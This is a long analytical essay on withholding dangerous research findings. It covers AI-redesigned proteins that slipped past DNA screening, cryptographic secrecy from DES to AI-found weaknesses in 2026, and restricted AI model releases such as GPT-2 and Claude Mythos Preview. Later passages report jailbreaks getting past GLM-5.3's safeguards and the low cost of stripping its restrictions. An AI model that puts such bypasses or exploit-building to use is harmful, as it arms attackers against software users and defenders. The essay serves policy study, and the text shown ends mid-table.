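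In the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2024) reported that some of the original screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned proteins, and at least one flagged almost none. After the updates, the tools caught an average of 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated more likely to keep their original function. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows whether the missed ones would work.

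In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues concluded in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that the updated software was still effective against widely used AI design tools. They expect it to become less effective as the design tools improve, and they want screening methods that predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles.

### Deciding what to publish

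The patch took weeks, but the team spent another year and a half or more deciding what to put in the paper. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience gave part of the reason at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Reviewers' opinions varied widely with how much risk each would accept. The most cautious could have an outsized influence, because authors tend to keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied.

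Diggans also pointed out that researchers cannot settle such disagreements by making the proteins and seeing how dangerous they are. The 18 members of the NSABB had faced the same problem when they disagreed about Fouchier's paper. By contrast, a software engineer who doubts that a flaw is serious can run the proof of concept on a spare machine.

When the team submitted its paper, the journal's peer reviewers asked for some of the details it had withheld. According to *When AI Meets Biology* (Horvitz, 2025), the solution was to place the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. Applicants for access give their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

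The team sorted the material into three tiers by how much it would help someone with bad intentions. The first tier holds the redesigned sequences, the second adds the screening results, and the third and strictest holds the code. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, says they compared each item with what a person could already do using public tools, and released it if publication would not change the risk. As a result, the *Science* paper contains much more than the preprint did.

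Anyone with a reason to need the data should be able to get access if they have a recognisable institution or a good reason for not having one. IBBIS sends rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. Microsoft provided an endowment to run the system permanently. The arrangement also provides for releasing the material once the risk subsides and for handing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access. The 2026 follow-up study also keeps its sensitive data at IBBIS.

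### Why only one case resembled an embargo

| | Bird flu papers | Redesigned proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for secrecy | A government board, after the researchers had submitted the papers | The researchers, on official advice, before submission |
| Fix available | None that anyone could install | Software update, first version within two weeks |
| Who had to act | Health authorities around the world | Screening software makers and DNA companies |
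| Controlled access | Promised, but not ready in time | Run by IBBIS |
| Time until full publication | Nearly seven months after the board's request | Two years after the discovery |
| Details still withheld | None | Some sequences, results and code |

The Microsoft team's secret, like PHP's, only had to be kept for a limited time, because it became less useful to attackers once DNA companies installed the update. There were also few of these companies. At CERT/CC's made-up rate of one leak per 1,000 parties, a group of 40 would keep a secret about 96% of the time. PHP's team had to tell nearly 100 vendors and then wait for the owners of many servers to update.

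The companies also had about five months between the July notice and the preprint. About 85% would have updated by then even at the slow rate from the first section, where 90% update within 180 days. Horvitz says the companies had widely adopted the fixes before the team went public, but gives no figure.

The bird flu finding was more like the master-key research of 2003, which described a weakness with no simple fix. Hiding the methods for a few months would not have made anyone safer afterwards, so the details would have had to stay secret until the world had good vaccines and much better surveillance. In early 2012, nobody had the permanent job of keeping such a secret.

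DNA screening differs somewhat from software. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi (2026) note in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a weakness in one tool often exists in the others too, because it comes from changes in biological knowledge or problems in the public data. A researcher who warns one supplier and then publishes may therefore expose the other suppliers. A consortium that maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences has drawn up agreements for handling such data, based on cybersecurity practice, and is setting up a permanent group to coordinate responses.

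The patch also works only on orders placed with companies that screen, and in the United States the guidance on screening is voluntary. Diggans agreed with Wittmann that DNA suppliers should not be the only barrier. He would like someone to repeat the study every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old when *Science* published it.

### Objections to restricting research

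The most obvious drawback of redaction is slower science. In *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011), the virologist Vincent Racaniello argued that unknown scientists with a fresh view often do the best experiments, and that restricting the H5N1 details would limit what anyone could eventually learn. A list of approved recipients tends to favour people the organisers have already heard of. Withholding data from an AI model can also hinder research. EvolutionaryScale left viral data out of the training of one of its protein models, which made the model less useful for some research on viruses.

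IBBIS partly answers Racaniello's objection by accepting applicants without an institution, but they still have to know that the data exist and be willing to ask. The better reply is that most of the Paraphrase paper is public. Supporters of the arrangement also hope the next team will move faster by copying it. The access system, which now exists, seems likely to save that team time, but the arguments about risk seem less likely to go faster. Diggans said the field still lacked agreed norms for what counts as dangerous information.

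Unequal access is harder to fix. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist then at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, told the same workshop that managed access would be expensive and that independent academics and small companies lack the money for it. Microsoft could afford an endowment, but a university laboratory with a similar finding may have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, unless a government pays. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out two principles, fair access and matching the restrictions to the risk.

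Neither principle would have satisfied every government in 2012. Countries where H5N1 circulates needed the details most urgently, and under a system run from Washington they would have had to apply for results about a virus in their own poultry. Governments may find an international body such as IBBIS easier to accept, but nobody has tested it on a finding that a government badly wants.

Details also spread informally. Fouchier gave a public talk before the board had seen the draft, and some reviewers will have remembered what they read. Both groups used well-known techniques, as the board noted, and reached similar results at about the same time, so other specialists might have done the same without the papers. Cutting the methods would mainly have hindered people with less expertise.

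Horvitz and Wittmann used public tools too, so an expert with the same idea could have repeated their work. Beal's answer was that withholding information can't stop people who already have the ability, but there is also no reason to make it easy for everyone else. This is a good argument for withholding a finished set of designs, which would save a less skilled person a great deal of work. It is a weaker argument for hiding the general finding, which the team published once the companies had the update.

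Confidentiality agreements can discourage leaks but cannot recall a file that someone has copied. IBBIS could show how well its system works by publishing how many people apply, how many it refuses and how long decisions take. A high refusal rate or a long wait would support Racaniello's complaint. Yassif reports that more experts now want similar controls for data that could train AI models to design dangerous pathogens. Such data would interest many more researchers than the Paraphrase files, so the committee would have more work and more people would hold copies.

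## Withheld methods in cryptography

The Microsoft team could publish its finding because the DNA companies had updated their software first. In cryptography, replacing a widely used algorithm can take ten years or more, so anyone who finds a way to break one has to keep the method secret for much longer or accept that others will use it. IBM's cipher designers kept such a method secret from 1974 until two academics published it in 1990. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms or publish the methods.

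### The attack that IBM kept quiet

In the 1970s the US government wanted a standard cipher for banks and other civilian users. IBM designed one, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reviewed it. It became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and in each round eight small tables replace groups of bits with other groups. IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them, and critics suspected for years that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

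Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. If the cipher's tables make some differences more likely than others, the pattern can survive several rounds and reveal bits of the key. Several ciphers of the period fell to this method, including FEAL, a 1987 Japanese design. DES held up surprisingly well, and the best attack of this kind on all 16 rounds needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or about 140 trillion. Small changes to the tables made the cipher much weaker.

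Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), explained in 1994 that the team had known of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's substitution tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for choosing those tables secret. Disclosing the reasons would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers, which would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

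IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years. This didn't endanger DES users, because DES was designed to resist the attack. But designers elsewhere couldn't defend against an attack they had never heard of, and FEAL's users were left with a cipher that was vulnerable to it. The secrecy also prolonged suspicion that DES had a hidden weakness, though its most serious weakness, a 56-bit key, was public from the start. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another.

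### GCHQ's head start

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, lost its lead sooner. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ classified all three discoveries.

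In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea, with a method like Williamson's. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ made its own work public only in 1997. Outsiders took about six years to rediscover Ellis's idea and four to rediscover Cocks's method, apparently without any hint that somebody had already succeeded.

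Two cases are too few to show how long such secrets usually last, and they are a biased sample. Historians mostly learn of a secret method after someone outside has found it too. Agencies may hold others that no outsider has rediscovered, so the typical secret could last longer than either of these did.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced

Almost every secure internet connection now uses the kind of cryptography that GCHQ kept secret. A browser uses it to agree on a key with a website and to check the site's digital signature, which shows that the site is genuine. Most of these connections rely on RSA or elliptic curves, a newer method with shorter keys. A large quantum computer could break both, so in 2024 NIST published the first standards for replacements, called post-quantum algorithms, which use different mathematics. The main ones are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for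 signatures.

AI models began finding new attacks while organisations were still making the change, and at first Anthropic published what its models found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) covers two attacks from July, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. On 30 November the company released papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, after showing drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. The main attack needs a quantum computer and beats older methods only on keys far larger than anyone uses.

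On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Both companies said they would not publish the findings. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

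Both companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, have restricted access to the findings, and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

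On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. In a statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office, it added that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

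British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed but saw no immediate threat. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster but recommended a "measured approach" for most others (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Investors reacted before anyone had said which algorithms were weak. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that bitcoin's price had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December. That day, four wallets inactive since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 coins to newer kinds of address, according to a CoinDesk report quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. An attacker would need an owner's public key to start work, and the oldest wallets make it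 visible to everyone, while many newer ones hide it until the owner spends the money.

### What the warning gave away

Outsiders had a likely answer within hours of the advisory. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, worked from its wording. The NSA had asked organisations to look for algorithms outside its approved list, and its examples included every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. The examples therefore covered P-256 and the Curve25519 family, the 256-bit curves that protect much of the internet, but not RSA. The NSA also accepted a combination of old and new algorithms that it had previously advised against, which Valsorda took as a sign of hurry. He concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agency mentioned no progress in quantum machines.

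Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's 2025 guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so its new advisory would have favoured them with or without a new attack. Hurst's explanation is that the agency knows how long its suppliers take to make changes. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, also read the list as pointing to elliptic curves, and later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. By then, Google and Mozilla were acting on the same suspicion, having announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

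Schneier warned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet exploit it. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack needed a hypothetical 2¹⁰⁰, a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years. The danger would be that somebody might improve the attack.

If the guesses are right, the warning revealed the target within a day but not the idea behind the attack. Even that could help others. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the most important thing anyone could reveal about the atomic bomb was that it worked, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. Mathematicians had failed for four decades to find a much faster attack on well-chosen curves, so a rival laboratory had good reason to use its computing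 budget on something else, but the warning now gives it a reason to try.

But P-256 was always an obvious target because so much depends on it. The hint is also less useful than the one Chainguard had about PHP. Chainguard could search a finite program for a flaw, but nobody can list the mathematical ideas that might work against a curve. Anthropic and OpenAI know the answer, so they could measure the effect by giving an older model the same problem many times, telling it in half of the runs that a solution exists, and comparing the success rates.

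Withholding which algorithms are affected also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST named no algorithms in its statement of 3 December. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew more had sworn secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. He feared that frightened organisations would rush upgrades and take down important systems.

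Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and points to ten days of rumours that had made the situation seem catastrophic. But waiting works best if nobody has started talking. By the time the government spoke, the rumours were a week old, and it could only choose between confirming them vaguely and confirming them specifically.

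### What two separate discoveries show

Two laboratories found such weaknesses within months of each other, so the withheld methods are less likely to stay secret. The findings are harder to attribute to luck at one company, and they suggest that another group with a similar model could do the same if it tried. The 2017 estimates of how often people rediscover software flaws would understate the risk here.

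But the announcement doesn't show that the two companies found the same weakness. If they found different ones, neither has been rediscovered. The companies also weren't fully independent, since both presumably train models on much of the same mathematical literature and read each other's publications. Nobody outside knows how many other groups looked for such weaknesses and failed.

The discovery dates would help, which may be one reason the companies withheld them. Suppose, for illustration, that both companies found the same weakness and that further discoveries come at random at a steady average rate. If the average gap between discoveries is a month, the chance that nobody else finds the weakness in the next six months is exp(−6), or about 0.2%. If the average gap is a year, the chance is exp(−0.5), or about 61%. Even with exact dates, a single gap is weak evidence. Under the same assumptions,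 the true average could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the observed gap to 20 times that gap. The rate is also unlikely to stay steady, because more groups will get strong models.

Schneier wrote that OpenAI's reported instruction to its researchers to stop working on code-breaking would help "for a few months", until openly available models caught up. The NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to two people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rules could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work.

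A long pause could leave the post-quantum replacements undertested. Schneier was at first surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are newer and less studied, so AI might do more damage to them. The way to find out is to attack them. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI was getting good at attacking them at the ideal time, while the world was still choosing its new algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar case in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

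Someone may also have found the weaknesses years ago. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew about them, and the history of DES shows that an agency can be well ahead of the public. If a hostile government already has the attack, withholding it now protects people only from other attackers.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

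So far the public has only the word of two companies and the agencies they briefed. Two techniques let a finder offer more than their word without revealing the method.

The simpler one uses a hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A researcher can therefore publish the hash of a sealed report now and the report later, and anyone can check that the report matches the hash. Anthropic did this in 2026 for flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found and that vendors had not yet fixed.

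A hash can still reveal a short secret. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted the hash of the title of Anthropic's unpublished lattice paper. Somebody had worked out the title by 7:10 the next morning, according to Mowshowitz. Nobody can run a hash backwards, but titles are short and use predictable words, so a computer can hash guesses until one matches. Adding a long random number, called a salt, before computing the hash prevents this. With a 128-bit salt, even somebody who guessed the title could not confirm it without trying up to 2¹²⁸ salts.

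Hashes show that a report existed by a certain date, but not that it is correct. A fraudster could post the hashes of ten contradictory reports and later reveal only the one that turned out right.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In 2026 Google's researchers used one to support their estimates of how large a quantum computer would need to be to break the 256-bit elliptic curves that cryptocurrencies use. They had designed a more efficient circuit, meaning the list of operations the machine would carry out, and didn't want to give it to future attackers. So they kept it secret and published a proof that a program had run the circuit's central part on many test inputs, checked the answers and counted the operations. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the circuit.

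A mistake in how the program checks the answers or counts operations would make the proof worthless. Green makes a related point in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), that computer-checked mathematical proofs depend heavily on the wording of the theorem, which a human expert often has to check.

Green also notes that complete attacks are easy to verify, because the finder can send others the code and let them see that it recovers keys. A finder who wanted to keep the code private could instead recover keys that outsiders supply. If the December attack still takes too much computation to run at full size, the companies could demonstrate it on smaller keys, or use a zero-knowledge proof of how much computation it would take. Each of these would confirm which algorithm is weak. Publishing salted hashes of their reports would not, but it would let outsiders check later what the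 companies knew in December.

### Using the time when replacement takes years

The deadlines for leaving RSA and elliptic curves run well past the few months that Schneier expects secrecy to last.

| Who | Target for moving to post-quantum algorithms |
|---|---|
| New US national security purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google, own systems | 2029 |
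| US federal agencies | 2030, brought forward from 2035 |
| UK, most important work | 1 January 2031 |

Hurst doubts that deadlines alone will get systems switched. US agencies had until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, a system of signatures for internet addresses, and nearly 17 years later NIST still finds federal sites without it. If 90% of systems take four years to switch, the formula from the first section implies that only about a quarter will have switched after six months, and those would mostly be the ones that are easiest to switch.

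Some parts of the change are much faster than others. Agreeing on keys with ML-KEM needs an update at both ends of a connection, and a combined version, which forces an attacker to break both the old and the new algorithm, is already widely available. Valsorda would start there. The update protects only messages sent after it, and an adversary may already have recorded years of encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while most people don't care who reads their shopping history that far ahead.

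Signatures are slower to replace, and most of the benefit comes at the end, when devices stop trusting the old root certificates. A browser or phone relies on a set of these roots to vouch for all other certificates. If an attacker can forge signatures under one old root, every device that still trusts it is exposed, even if the device also trusts the new one.

A rule associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows how much extra secrecy is worth in each case. Let X be the number of years a message must stay secret, Y the years until the replacement is complete, and Z the years until attackers have a working method. Messages are at risk if

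X + Y > Z

and the difference is the number of years' worth of traffic that attackers could read while it still matters. Take invented values of 10, 4 and 3 years. Attackers could read 11 years' worth of traffic, and could forge signatures for one year. If the method stayed secret for another year, the readable traffic would fall only to ten years' worth, but the period of forgery would disappear. Switching the key exchange after one year instead of four would cut the readable traffic to eight years' worth, even if the method came out on schedule.

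Equipment that can't change its algorithm is the hardest case, since a device bought today may still be running in 20 years. Hurst suggests that buyers ask each vendor now to show how a device would switch the algorithm it uses to check updates. If switching would require replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose a different product.

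## Language models kept from the public: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Anthropic and OpenAI have not released the models that found the December weaknesses, so they are withholding the tools as well as the findings. AI companies have withheld models on safety grounds since 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Outsiders published a copy of the largest version after six months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Within five months anyone could download a Chinese model that built exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview did.

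### Weights and access

A language model's weights are the numbers adjusted during its training, and they determine how it responds to any input. The largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights, which fill about six gigabytes at four bytes each. Anyone who has the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, copy it and train it further.

A company can withhold a model's weights and still let people use the model by running it on its own servers and taking requests over the internet. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what the company can then do about misuse: monitor requests, improve its safeguards when somebody finds a way round them, ban users and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options. The company can still train the model to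 refuse harmful requests before publishing the weights, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger GPT-2 models and offered no public service in their place. Anthropic does not publish the weights of any Claude model, and with Mythos Preview it also limited who could send requests.

Leaked model weights are as hard to recall as a leaked design, but weights are easier to guard because customers don't need a copy, whereas Kerckhoffs's officers all needed the codebook. A model's abilities are more like a finding, since another laboratory can reproduce them by training its own model, without seeing the weights. Even perfect security for the weights therefore protects the public only until someone else trains a model with the same abilities.

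### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, more coherently than earlier models did. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 with a paper describing how it worked, but released only the smallest of its four versions because it worried that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Larger models tend to write more coherent text, so OpenAI released the versions one at a time. In a paper that VentureBeat quoted that August, its researchers wrote that this gave them time to analyse the risks and apply what they learned from the smaller models to the larger ones.

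| Released in 2019 | Weights | Credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found each version's text. Going from 355 million weights to 774 million raised the score by 0.65, and doubling the size again added only 0.19. In November, OpenAI cited the small second increase as a reason for releasing the largest version. By this measure, OpenAI had already given up most of the protection when it released the 774-million-weight version in August.

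OpenAI also shared the larger models privately with research partners. In August OpenAI expected to release the last version within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its plans. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI had published the method, so another group mainly needed a similar collection of text and enough computing power.

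Any one of these groups could end the delay for everyone by publishing its model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced his own replica, then decided against publishing it after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs, which was the same size as the largest GPT-2. They had trained it on web pages of the kind OpenAI's paper described, and estimated that the training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

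The staged release therefore kept a model of that size from the public for a little over six months. OpenAI released its own model about eleven weeks later. By then it had a detector that recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, but it considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November. It had seen discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could train the model further on their own propaganda.

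The delay may have prevented some misuse, but it seems more likely that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, because the Brown copy and the nearly as convincing 774-million-parameter version had been freely available for over two months without any known harm. If so, GPT-2 provides little evidence about the value of withholding a dangerous model, but it shows how soon others can copy a well-described one.

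### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 than OpenAI had for GPT-2. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and later turned published patches into exploits within hours. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and not all of them to be careful, so it chose to help defenders prepare in the meantime.

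The programme, called Project Glasswing, began with 11 founding partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Just Security. About 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to non-profit groups working on open-source security. Glasswing later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

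Anthropic's main argument against a general release was that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. Safeguards against hacking are hard to design because defenders and attackers ask models for much the same help. An engineer checking a server and a thief planning to break into it may both ask whether a flaw is exploitable.

### What the partners found and fixed

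According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare had found about 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found for Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

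Anthropic has published more about its own scans of over 1,000 open-source projects. The May figures in the table combine Anthropic's figures with the Cloud Security Alliance's. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which compares Anthropic's public ledger of findings with its dashboard. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

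| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard |

Even the higher September count is only 1.6% of the findings. If about 90% of the findings are real and maintainers keep fixing 421 every five months, fixing all the real ones will take more than 20 years. This estimate is pessimistic because many of the flaws are minor and maintainers may get faster.

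The delay comes from the people who check and fix the flaws. Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduces each flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. Volunteers then write and release the patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up. Of the 1,752 findings reviewers had examined by May, 90.6% were real and 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical, as the model had estimated.

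Garrity doubts the accuracy rate, partly because the ledger contains more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. But 247 is just under 10% of the roughly 2,500 findings that Anthropic had reported, which is close to its stated error rate. Maintainers may yet reject more of the reports they haven't handled. His evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

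Maintainers had also patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. The longer a flaw goes unreported, the more likely an attacker is to find it too. Outsiders can't examine the unreported flaws, though Anthropic has published hashes of some reports so that outsiders can check those reports later.

Owners who scan their own code patch flaws much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool for business customers, they used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's scans by then. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws its customers patched were, but it suggests that having staff who can fix the code matters more than having the strongest model to search it.

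### When other models caught up

When Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The best earlier public model in that comparison passed 52.4%.

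Mythos Preview kept a long lead at building complete exploits. On ExploitBench, the earlier test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, it got much further than GPT-5.5. Ordinary GPT-5.5 customers also face safeguards that are normally off during evaluations, so a public release gives attackers less capability than the test scores suggest.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Compared with Mythos Preview |
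|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | Anyone, with safeguards | Slightly ahead on expert tasks, far behind on exploits |
| By June | Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, with safeguards | Successor generation, sold beside a restricted Mythos 5 |
| Late July | Kimi K3 | Anyone, as open weights | No complete exploits on ExploitBench |
| Late August | GLM-5.3 | Anyone, as open weights | Nearly equal on two exploit tests |

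In June the US government had Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version, offline in a dispute over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that after about two weeks officials let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Fable was back in use by August, when a researcher used it to find the cohttp flaw.

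Open-weight models still lagged well behind in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 never gained full control on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, but four closed models that anyone could use had already done so.

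GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2, over a much longer period. In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that attackers now had the kind of model that Glasswing was meant to get ahead of.

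*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarised their two main tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, never did. One researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

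Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, but none worked on the protected Claude models. Vonk reports that removing GLM-5.3's restrictions altogether costs about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this contrast, but other groups found similar hacking ability in GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had it attack six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

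Glasswing's partners had a head start of about 143 days over people who wanted such a model without any controls, counting from 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

### How far open models lag

Researchers usually measure the lag in months. They take an open model's score, find when a closed model first scored as well, and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this method for general ability, with an index that combines many tests.

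| Measured by | Published in 2026 | Open models | General lag | Lag on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
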